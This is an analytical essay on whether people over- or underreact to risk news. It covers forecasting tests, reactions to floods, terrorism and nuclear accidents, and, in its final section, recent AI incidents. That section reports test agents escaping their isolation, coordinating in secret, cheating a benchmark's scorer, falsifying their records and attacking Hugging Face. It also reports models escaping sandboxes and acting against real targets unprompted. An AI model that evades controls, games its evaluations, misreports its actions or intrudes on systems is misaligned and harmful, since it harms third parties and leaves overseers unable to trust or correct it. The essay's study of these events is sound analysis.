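A group can underreact even when each member overreacts. Suppose, for example, that a quantity will equal 20 plus the effects of four separate pieces of news, each equally likely to add 5 or subtract 5. Four forecasters start with an estimate of 20, and each learns one piece of news.

A forecaster with good news should move from 20 to 25, because the other three pieces of news are as likely to be bad as good. Suppose each forecaster overreacts by half and moves to 27.5 instead. The outcome will average 25 in such cases, so forecasters who revise up by 7.5 end up 2.5 too high on average, and b for individuals is −2.5/7.5, or about −0.33.

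Suppose all four pieces of news are good. The outcome is 40, but the consensus is only 27.5 because each forecaster has responded to a quarter of the news. The consensus moved by 7.5 and still fell 12.5 short, so b is 12.5/7.5, or 1.67. Other combinations of news give the same ratio, except when good and bad news cancel and the consensus doesn't move. If the forecasters had been rational, the consensus would have stopped at 25 and b would have been 3. Their overreaction reduced the group's apparent underreaction, but it wasn't nearly enough to make up for the news each of them had missed.

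Bordalo and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, except that forecasters in their model see different blurred readings of the same quantity. They estimate that individuals react about 50% more than they should, as in the example. The surveys also suggest that forecasters respond to different news. In 74% of quarters in one survey, fewer than 80% of forecasters revised their forecasts of real output in the same direction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) warned in an earlier draft, *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, that judging individuals by the consensus is misleading.

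This explanation depends on people having different information. If all four forecasters in the example learned the same piece of news, they would all move to 27.5, and the consensus would overreact as much as each of them did. A front-page AI incident is closer to this case, while technical findings scattered across dozens of papers are closer to the original example. The average estimate of AI risk could therefore overshoot after an incident and lag behind the research between incidents, even if each person consistently overreacts to the news they see.

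A single b can also hide differences between kinds of news. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that professional forecasters revised their inflation forecasts too much overall but underreacted to some public information. They attribute both errors to overconfidence. Forecasters who think their own information is better than it is will overreact to it. If they also think other people are poorly informed, they will either overreact or underreact to any published figure that reflects what other people know.

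Whether forecasts overreact or underreact also depends on how far ahead people are forecasting. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, examined average forecasts of growth, inflation, investment and consumption in 89 countries. The averages underreacted at horizons of a year or less and overreacted at two years or more. The overreaction was more than twice as large at six to ten years as at five. Halperin and Mazlish think distant forecasts may rest on weaker evidence, and people in the card experiments also overreact to weak evidence. Most questions about AI catastrophe concern a more distant future than any of these forecasts. If the pattern continues, even the average estimate will move too much, but nobody has the outcomes needed to check.

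### Tests that need no outcome

Two other tests use only the forecasts. The simpler one, from Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), checks whether forecasters' revisions predict their later revisions. The martingale property implies that they shouldn't.

Suppose someone's estimate of the chance that an event will happen by 2040 rises from 10% to 14%, then to 17% and 19%, with no fresh news after the first change. That person probably underreacted to the news at first and took it in gradually. If the estimate jumps from 10% to 20% and then returns to 12% without any reassuring news, the first move was probably too large. Over many questions, revisions tend to continue in the same direction when people underreact and to reverse when they overreact. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found that revisions followed earlier ones in the same direction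 in 50 of 51 tests.

The question has to refer to the same event each time, as in "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2040?" Asking "Will AI cause a catastrophe in the next ten years?" doesn't work because it covers a different period each time someone asks it. A forecaster also needs to make at least two revisions, and many more for a reliable result. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that researchers with only a few forecasts per event can make the test more powerful by pooling several events.

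The test is less informative about average beliefs than about individual ones. If a tenth of the public hears about an AI incident each month, the average risk estimate will climb for most of a year, even though each person changes their mind once and by the right amount. A slow rise in the average therefore doesn't show that any individual underreacted to what they knew.

The other test, from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, starts from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be getting somewhere. It compares two quantities:

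movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) at the start − p(1 − p) at the end

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is zero when someone is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. For a rational person, movement and uncertainty reduction must be equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives. To see why, take a single change from p to q. A little algebra shows that

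movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The first bracket is fixed before the news arrives. The average of q is p by the martingale property, so the second bracket averages zero, and so does the product. A positive average is excess movement, and it means that estimates tend to drift back towards 50%.

The person from the first section illustrates how the average works. They start at 10% and would move to 25% after an incident or to just under 8% after a quiet year.

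| | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (12% likely) | 0.0225 | −0.0975 | 0.1200 |
| Quiet year (88% likely) | 0.0004 | 0.0168 | −0.0164 |
| Weighted average | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0 |

The person in the table updates perfectly, yet shows a large excess of movement whenever an incident happens. Many quiet years offset this excess. A researcher who collected estimates only around AI incidents would therefore find excess movement in people who had made no mistake. To avoid this, the researcher must also collect estimates from periods when an incident could have happened but didn't.

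Suppose someone's estimate rises from 10% to 30% after an incident, then falls to 15% some months later. The movement is 0.2² + 0.15², or 0.0625. Uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.1275, so the uncertainty reduction is −0.0375. The person changed their mind a good deal and ended up less certain than before.

This path looks like overreaction, but a single path can't prove it. A rational person's movement and uncertainty reduction need to match only on average, so the news they happen to receive can produce a path like this. With the right kind of evidence, a rational person who started at 10% could follow this exact path as often as 27% of the time.

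One person's series of estimates is suspicious by itself only if it moves a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational person starts at 10% and eventually learns the answer, total movement can exceed 1.64 no more than 5% of the time. Reaching that total would take 41 swings between 10% and 30%. There is no similar minimum. They describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one makes a rational observer slightly more confident, and the observer may end up certain of the result with almost no movement. So an estimate of AI risk that has barely moved in years doesn't by itself show underreaction.

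The test becomes useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement across all the data is at least 3, which is equivalent to about 133 changes from 10% to 25%. They applied it to 3,408 people who estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update as often as they liked. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. The excess also seemed to be a personal trait, because people whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half.

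People can produce excess movement by treating new evidence as too strong or by giving too little weight to what they already believed, so finding it doesn't show which mistake they made. The test's results can also conflict with those of Nordhaus's test. An estimate that rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30% has moved in the same direction twice, which suggests underreaction, but it also shows excess movement because it has moved towards 50%. If estimates of AI risk start low and rise over several years, a researcher could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test.

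### Noise in the answers

People don't report their beliefs exactly, and the resulting noise looks like overreaction. Suppose someone's real estimate stays at 20%, but in one survey they carelessly answer 30%. Their recorded forecast rises by 10 points, which makes it 10 points too high, and then falls back in the next survey. The regression, Nordhaus's test and the excess movement test will all count this as overreaction.

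Augenblick and Rabin think noise had little effect on their result. For noise alone to explain the 20% excess, people who really believed 50% would have to give answers that were typically off by 13 points. But their forecasters were following events that soon resolved, so real changes in belief were large. Estimates of AI catastrophe may change very little in a year. In the example above, a rational person who starts at 10% should show an average movement of 0.0031. If that person's answers are typically off by 5 points, the noise adds 0.005, and their beliefs will seem to move more than two and a half times as much as they should.

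Bordalo and colleagues reduced the problem by using revisions of the forecast for one date to predict errors in the forecast for another, so that a slip in one answer couldn't affect both the revision and the error. They still found overreaction. Surveys about AI could do something similar by asking for the same probability in two ways, then using one version of the question to measure the revision and the other to measure the error.

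### Changing conditions and rational learning

The value of b may soon change. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, in which Tabor summarises joint work with the economist Roman Frydman, re-examines the inflation forecasts that made the regression famous. In the 1970s, b was 1.117, but from 1980 to 2019 it was 0.072, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Frydman and Tabor estimated the dates of the changes from the data, they found clear underreaction only from 1972 to early 1974. The best-known result in this literature may therefore depend mainly on how forecasters coped with a few years of unusual inflation. A b estimated from the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 might also hold only for a short period.

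Good statistical methods can also fail the regression test. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) used machine-learning programs to forecast company earnings. The programs passed the test for forecasts one year ahead but overreacted strongly in forecasts two years ahead. Panic can't explain this overreaction, and the programs' typical squared errors were 7% smaller than those of human analysts.

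Frank and colleagues explain this by two effects. The programs treat some of the noise in company accounts as real news, which makes b negative. They are also designed to shrink their estimates towards zero, which makes forecasts from noisy data more accurate and pushes b up. When the researchers increased the shrinking, b rose as predicted. In their model, though, the forecaster uses only the latest figure. Someone who knew how the figures were generated and combined all the past ones correctly would pass the test. The programs' failure is therefore evidence that their method is imperfect, though it was still better than the human alternative.

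Rational people can also fail these tests because they are still learning how the world works. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly and gave them real data on US interest rates. In 1951 these forecasters believed rates probably wouldn't stay far from their usual level for long, which was reasonable after a long history of stable rates. Rates then rose and fell much further than anyone had experienced. The simulated forecasters adjusted too slowly, and their forecasts failed the regression and other standard tests in the same way as real professionals' forecasts.

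In further simulations, Farmer and colleagues varied the forecasters' starting beliefs. Forecasters who expected shocks to interest rates to fade sooner than they did seemed to underreact, while those who expected them to last longer seemed to overreact. Only forecasters whose starting beliefs happened to be centred on the truth passed. The others were still far from the truth even after 70 years of data, because short-term ups and downs contain little information about long-term behaviour.

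Overreaction and underreaction are defined relative to a person's own prior, but the tests for them depend on what actually happened. Suppose someone began the decade thinking that AI would improve slowly, and has raised their estimate of the risk every year since. Nordhaus's test would suggest underreaction. But they may have started with a mistaken prior and responded correctly to each piece of evidence. A mistaken prior is likely to last longest when evidence accumulates slowly, as it does for the long-run danger from AI.

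### A thousand people and one event

A large survey can make evidence of overreaction or underreaction look much stronger than it is. Suppose a pollster questions 1,000 people before and after an AI incident, and their average estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 20%. The large sample makes it fairly certain that people became more worried, but it does very little to show that they became too worried, because they all reacted to the same event and later events will prove most of them right or wrong together.

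Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, then n people provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 2. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 10. Interviewing 10,000 people instead would hardly change either figure.

Augenblick and Rabin's study of forecasters used 593,218 estimates, but they accounted for the tendency of people's estimates to move together when responding to the same event. Their result was convincing because they had 291 events. Most of the public has heard of far fewer AI incidents, and a period with three of them provides close to three independent observations.

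### Applying the tests to AI risk

Questions that resolve soon, such as how many serious incidents will happen in a year, can supply the outcomes the regression needs. Their results may not carry over to beliefs about catastrophe, because people in Fan and colleagues' experiments erred in different directions when they forecast the next event and when they judged the underlying state. Tests of individuals also require the same people to answer repeatedly, which rules out polls that interview a new sample each time. One possible source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding accuracy in past forecasting tournaments).

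| Test | Data it needs | Can AI risk estimates supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal or drift in prices | A long history of prices and a model of fair returns | No. No asset tracks the probability of an AI catastrophe. |
| Error on revision, for the consensus | Repeated average forecasts on many questions, with outcomes | Only for questions that resolve soon. |
| Error on revision, for individuals | Repeated forecasts by the same people on many questions, with outcomes | Only for questions that resolve soon, and only from a panel. |
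| Nordhaus's test | At least three forecasts of the same event by the same person, for many people and events | Yes in principle, even for catastrophe by a fixed date, but people's revisions mostly follow the same few events. |
| Excess movement | Repeated probabilities from the same people, total movement of at least 3, many independent events, and quiet periods as well as incidents | Partly. It needs no outcome, but changes in long-run estimates are small compared with the noise, and there are few independent events. |

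## What happened to risk judgments after disasters in other fields?

Unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe, the risk of some disasters is known well enough for researchers to compare it with people's reactions. Engineers can estimate the yearly chance of a flood, and governments count road deaths. In most of these cases, people reacted quickly, and the reaction faded over the following months or years.

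### Flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it for a home that has just flooded. A rise in purchases after a flood is therefore a reasonable sign that people have become more worried about the next one. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) followed purchases in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007 and compared those that suffered a major flood with others in the same state and year.

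Flood insurance purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood. The number of policies per person was 9% higher the year after a flood than before it, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The official flood maps hardly changed over this period, and a flood in one year didn't make a flood in the next more likely, so the hazard probably stayed about the same.

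Homeowners' purchases of flood insurance rose as much after less costly floods as after more costly ones. They rose again when the same community flooded a second time, which is some evidence against the conjecture that people react too little to familiar risks.

Gallagher then asked whether people who knew the whole flood record and followed Bayes' rule would behave like this. In the standard model, a homeowner estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

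estimate = (floods seen + α) / (years seen + α + β)

where α and β describe the starting belief. With α = 1 and β = 9, the homeowner starts as if they had already seen one flood in ten years. Five floods in the next 50 years would leave the estimate at 6/60, or 10%. Another flood the year after would raise it to 7/61, or 11.5%, and nine quiet years would bring it back to 10%. One more flood changes little because the record is already long.

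Real purchases jumped higher and fell faster than this model predicted. The model fitted much better when Gallagher gave older years less weight, multiplying each year's weight by a number δ, below 1, for every year since. With δ = 0.9, the 50 years together count as about ten and the five floods as about one, so the estimate is still about 10%. A new flood now raises the estimate to 14.5%, and it returns to 10% after about six years without a flood.

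Homeowners might discount past floods because they forget them, or because they moved in recently and never learned of them. When Gallagher assumed that people counted only the floods since their arrival, using national migration rates, the model could often match the data without any forgetting. Direct evidence for the migration explanation is mixed. The effect faded faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with many new arrivals didn't differ clearly from the rest. Availability would produce the same pattern.

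Some of the rise in flood insurance purchases after disasters comes from a federal rule. Carolyn Kousky explains in the magazine *Resources* that people in high-risk areas who receive federal disaster aid have to buy flood insurance. In *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* (2017), she studied the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010 and found that purchases rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, with the effect gone within three years. After she accounted for the policies that the aid rule required, the rise was 1.5%.

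Gallagher also found that flood insurance purchases rose by about 3% in communities that had not flooded but received the same local television news as one that had, even when the flood was hundreds of miles away. The rule can't explain this rise, because residents there would not have qualified for aid. The rise was no larger when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own. This is the study's best evidence of overreaction, because people seem to have responded to the coverage without considering how relevant it was to their own homes.

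In the study, flooded communities bought about three times as many extra policies as those that only saw the flood on television, but this may not mean that experience affects purchases more than news does. If only about a fifth of the local rise was voluntary, as Kousky's figures for hurricanes suggest, the difference in voluntary purchases could disappear.

### House prices in flood zones

If buyers take flood risk into account, a home in a flood zone should sell for less than a similar one outside it. *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums* (Bin and Landry, 2013) found no such discount in Pitt County, North Carolina, before Hurricane Fran in 1996. Homes in the flood zone sold for 5.7% less after Fran and 8.8% less after Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the discount had essentially disappeared five or six years after Floyd. *Forgetting the Flood* (Atreya, Ferreira and Kriesel, 2013) found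 that a discount followed a severe 1994 flood in Dougherty County, Georgia, and disappeared after four to nine years.

These results are hard to interpret because a flood also damages houses. If prices fall after a flood and recover over the next few years, the recovery could reflect fading fear or repairs. Beltrán, Maddison and Elliott (2019), in *The impact of flooding on property prices*, used repeat sales of 4.8 million homes in England. Prices in postcodes that had flooded completely from inland waters were 24.9% lower just afterwards, with no clear difference after five years. They also describe a later study of the 1994 Georgia flood that separated homes that had flooded from those that had only been at risk, and found no significant extra discount for being in the flood zone. The price recovery in Georgia may therefore have been mostly due to repairs.

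Homes that a storm narrowly missed provide a better test. *Flood Risk and Salience* (Bakkensen, Ding and Ma, 2018) studied Florida counties next to those that the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 had damaged. Home prices in the high-risk flood zones of these neighboring counties fell by about 8% relative to low-risk zones and to counties further away. The drop seems to reflect a real change in how buyers thought about floods.

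This reaction isn't universal. In May 2023, a flood in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna displaced 45,000 people. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) examined about 550,000 mortgages and found no fall in the prices of nearby homes that were at risk but had stayed dry. Across Italy, though, at-risk homes sold for about 1% less than others, and for 4% less in Tuscany, which floods often. Younger buyers got no discount. Concern about floods in Italy seems to have built up over many events and not to have jumped after the largest one, in 2023.

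The choice of risk measure can also change the result. *Who Has the Upper HAND in a Hurricane* (Plough, Olmstead and Wrenn, 2026) found that homes in Houston's official flood zones sometimes sold for more after a hurricane, perhaps because owners had repaired and improved them. Prices followed the expected pattern when the study measured risk by a home's height above the nearest drainage channel.

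It is also unclear whether buyers who marked down at-risk homes after a flood were overreacting or correcting an earlier underestimate of the risk. Bellaver and colleagues cite a study by Hino and Burke, who found that American homes in flood zones normally sell at a discount of 1.4 to 2.1%, although the cost of fairly priced insurance would justify 4.7 to 10.6%. The discounts in Pitt County after the two hurricanes were within the justified range, but Hino and Burke didn't calculate that range for Pitt County itself. If buyers had been underestimating the risk for years, a jump too large for the evidence in a single flood can still bring them closer to the truth, and letting the discount fade was the larger mistake.

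### Travel after terrorist attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and passenger miles that October were 20% lower than a year earlier. Driving was the obvious alternative on many routes. But Perkins reported in Science News that driving the length of an average nonstop flight carried about 65 times the risk of death of flying it, even counting the airline deaths on 11 September.

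*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimates that 1,595 more Americans died on the road in the twelve months after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying. That is about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes. In the first eight months of 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier. The increase was about 3% for the twelve months after the attacks and then fell to 0.5%. At first, it was largest on rural interstate highways, at 5.2%, as one would expect if people were replacing flights. In each of the twelve months after the attacks, there were more fatal crashes than the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000.

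Gigerenzer's estimate of the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks depends on how much driving would have grown without them. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, summarise a critique by Su and colleagues, who pointed out that American driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004. By that standard, the 3% growth after the attacks was normal, and the 0.9% growth before them was unusually low. Su and colleagues found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse. A later state-by-state analysis supported Gigerenzer. It found that monthly driving rose by 27 miles per person in late 2001, compared with the usual 10, and rose most where people had plenty of highways.

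Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. That is nearly 1,000 in three months, compared with about 340 by Gigerenzer's method. They thought the total might be as high as 2,300, with the effect weakening over time. The switch to driving probably killed people, but the number is uncertain by a factor of at least two. Some of the extra driving may also have been due to new security checks that made flying slower, rather than to fear.

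After later attacks in Europe, the harm caused by fear of train travel depended heavily on which alternative people had. Bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004, and Spaniards travelled less by train for about two months. They didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. After bombs killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected from past trends and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads with regular counts. A bicycle trip in London was about 16 times as likely to end in death as an Underground trip. In the second half of 2005 there were 214 more cycling casualties than expected, most of them presumably injuries.

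### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents have had longer-lasting effects in some countries than in others. CBS News asked Americans several times over more than three decades whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants:

| Poll | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania | 46% |
| 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union | 34% |
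| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan | 43% |

Approval was lower after each accident and recovered in the long calm after Chernobyl. The polls are too far apart in time to show how much of each fall was due to the accident. Gallup's yearly survey is more useful for Fukushima. It asked a different question, about the use of nuclear energy, and found 57% in favour both just before the accident and a year later, so any large change in American opinion on that question must have reversed within the year.

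Opinion moved further in Japan. A survey in 47 countries by Gallup International, a separate organisation, found that support for nuclear power fell from 57% to 49% overall within weeks of Fukushima, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. But the interviewers asked people about their earlier views after the accident, and people often misremember such views.

Nuclear power remained one of the safer ways to make electricity, measured by deaths per unit of energy. Coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths, mostly through air pollution. That doesn't prove that the public overestimated the danger, because support for nuclear power also depends on its cost, trust in its operators, and the alternatives. Policy changes can also outlast changes in opinion. Germany had extended its reactors' operating lives in 2010, but it shut the oldest within days of Fukushima, passed a law to close the rest, and switched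 off the last three in 2023.

### Why some reactions last longer

The reactions lasted from two months on Spanish trains to nine years in American flood insurance. Part of the difference is probably due to the kind of decision people faced. A commuter chooses how to travel every morning and soon tires of a slow alternative, while a homeowner with a policy gets a renewal notice each year and may just keep paying. So how long people change their behaviour is a poor guide to how long they stay worried.

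Familiarity doesn't have a consistent effect either. Spain had lived through decades of terrorist bombings, which may be why the reaction there was brief. American communities reacted in much the same way to each new flood, and Italian buyers seem to have reacted only after several.

Local experience often appears to matter, as in Japan after Fukushima, but few people will experience an AI incident directly. Most will learn about it from the news, like Gallagher's television viewers, who reacted less than people in flooded communities and didn't distinguish between relevant and irrelevant floods. If the same pattern holds for AI, the public's reaction to an incident will depend more on the amount of coverage than on whether the system involved resembles the ones people use.

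### When the hazard itself is changing

Discounting old floods is a mistake only if the chance of a flood has stayed the same. If the chance has been changing, older years are weaker evidence about next year, and it can be correct for risk estimates to rise sharply after a flood and then fall quickly. AI is closer to this second case because the systems keep changing, so a similar rise and fall in estimates of AI risk would not show the same mistake.

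The fade could also be wrong if the hazard is growing. In the flood example, suppose the yearly chance was 10% when the latest flood struck and has grown by a fifth every year since. After five quiet years, the chance for the sixth would be about 30%. The homeowner who discounts the past and the one who remembers everything would both put it at 10.6%, because both assume that the hazard stays the same.

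Quiet years are fairly weak evidence against a growing hazard. The chance of five in a row is 37% if the hazard is growing at this rate and 59% if it is fixed at 10%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give growth a probability of 39%. But their estimate for the coming year should have risen over those five years, from 11% to about 18%. This doesn't violate the martingale property, because each estimate is about a different year.

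The hazard from AI could also shrink after an incident, if companies withdraw a model or improve their safeguards, and people would then be right to lower their estimates of the risk. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the hazard that doesn't depend on waiting for the next disaster. New York's flood maps are one such measure, and officials redrew them to reflect three decades of climate change. Gibson, Mullins and Hill (2019) found that homes Hurricane Sandy hadn't flooded lost 18% of their value after the new maps placed them in the flood zone. Insurance costs may explain some of that loss, but it suggests that a technical document can affect people's judgment of a risk as much as a storm does when it concerns their own house.

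## Which AI incidents drew a reaction, and which passed almost unnoticed?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have drawn more official attention than any earlier case of an AI system doing harm. In the eight months before it, reports came out that hackers had used AI to steal the records of millions of Mexicans, and that an AI agent had wrecked a victim's database in an extortion attempt. Few people outside computer security noticed either incident.

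### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the most the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these account for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

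The agents got past the controls that isolated them and set up a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used the board, and within four hours they had a way to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, partly by falsifying the records of what they had done. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

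About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this project. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

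Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI didn't notice until its alarms went off on 19 July, by which time agents were also breaking into its own research computers. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

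OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August made the company look worse. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and restarted the tests without understanding that agents had been communicating. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that the tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. More reassuringly, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. METR and Redwood could check neither the estimate nor this finding, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July.

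In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over an obscure German programming wiki in May and June. 80,000 Hours puts the number of edits at roughly 17,000. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), the European Union is investigating.

### The quieter incidents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) called this "a fundamental shift". TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) reports that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Only some of the attacks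 succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented findings. The campaign made front pages, but the largest response in Washington, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

The breach of Mexican government agencies did far more damage. According to Live Science, a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. They took 195 million identities and tax records, among much else. The security company Gambit Security published the findings on 24 February. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes Gambit's researchers as saying that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent and then complied. OpenAI's account differs. It said its tools refused, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's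 Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. In May another security company, Dragos, added that Claude had identified a Mexican water utility's control systems as a target, although the attackers had shown no prior interest in them. The attempt to breach those systems failed.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview that an early version had escaped a sealed test environment and emailed a researcher. The model then posted details of its success on several obscure public websites. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* treats this as a close precedent for what happened in July, which overstates the similarity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* makes clear that the researchers had told the model to escape and make contact, though not to post about it.

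On 1 July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the security company Sysdig considers the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. The agent encrypted 1,342 of the victim's records and never saved the key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. Sysdig inferred that an AI was in charge partly from how quickly the attacker corrected errors, in one case within 31 seconds. Clark acknowledges that none of the techniques were new. CyberScoop, however, wrote that the agent didn't accomplish every step, and Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) argues that a person, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing it.

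The events of July brought further cases to light. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three in which its models had intruded on real companies. It blamed the intrusions on an outside evaluator's misconfigured test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

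| Made public | What happened | Harm | Who disclosed it | Press and official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | State-backed hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | Some successful break-ins | Anthropic, in a dedicated report | Front pages; one shared congressional hearing |
| February 2026 | Hackers used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican agencies | Theft of 195 million identities and tax records | Gambit Security | Some press coverage; little official response |
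| April 2026 | Mythos Preview escaped a test on instruction, then publicised it unasked | None reported | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | Technology press; officials reacted to the model's hacking ability |
| 1 July 2026 | JadePuffer ransomware | One victim's data destroyed | Sysdig | Mostly the security trade press |
| 16 and 21 July 2026 | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Some private data and credentials taken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | International coverage; inquiries by Congress and US states |
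| 30 July and 4 August 2026 | Models under test acted against real targets | Three companies intruded on; no known harm in the UK case | Anthropic; UK AI Security Institute | Covered mainly as sequels to July |
| October 2026 | Claude acted on real websites without permission | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Press coverage, partly of a false tip to police |

The size of the reaction to these incidents does not match the harm they caused. The Mexican breach affected more people than all the other incidents in the table combined, while Hugging Face recovered quickly.

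### Why July stood out

An AI that escapes from its makers is a familiar film plot. A reader commented under Hugging Face's announcement that the attack was "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) refers in its title to the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. A good story can win attention for a minor event. In one of the cases behind the October coverage, Claude had sent a police website a false tip about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

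But the Mythos escape, with its email and its sandwich, was a good story too, and few officials reacted to it. The story lacked disobedience, because the model had instructions to get out, and this also makes it weaker evidence. Agents that attack a company without being told to are closer both to the films and to what AI safety researchers had been warning about. A stronger reaction to what happened in July could therefore be a response to the plot or to the evidence.

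*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts more weight on who reports the incident. In July a leading AI company announced that its own models had done something unprecedented. Two lesser-known security firms reported the Mexican breach and JadePuffer, and Anthropic's account of the Mythos escape was one passage in a very long document. The November campaign partly fits this explanation, since Anthropic published a separate report on it and the press covered it widely. But officials did little in response, so a prominent source seems to be enough to attract press coverage but not to prompt official action.

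Trusting the source is also partly reasonable, because OpenAI had the records and was admitting to something embarrassing, while Gambit and Sysdig sell security and benefit from alarming news. But not everyone found the admission credible. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". People have long suspected AI companies of advertising their models by calling them dangerous.

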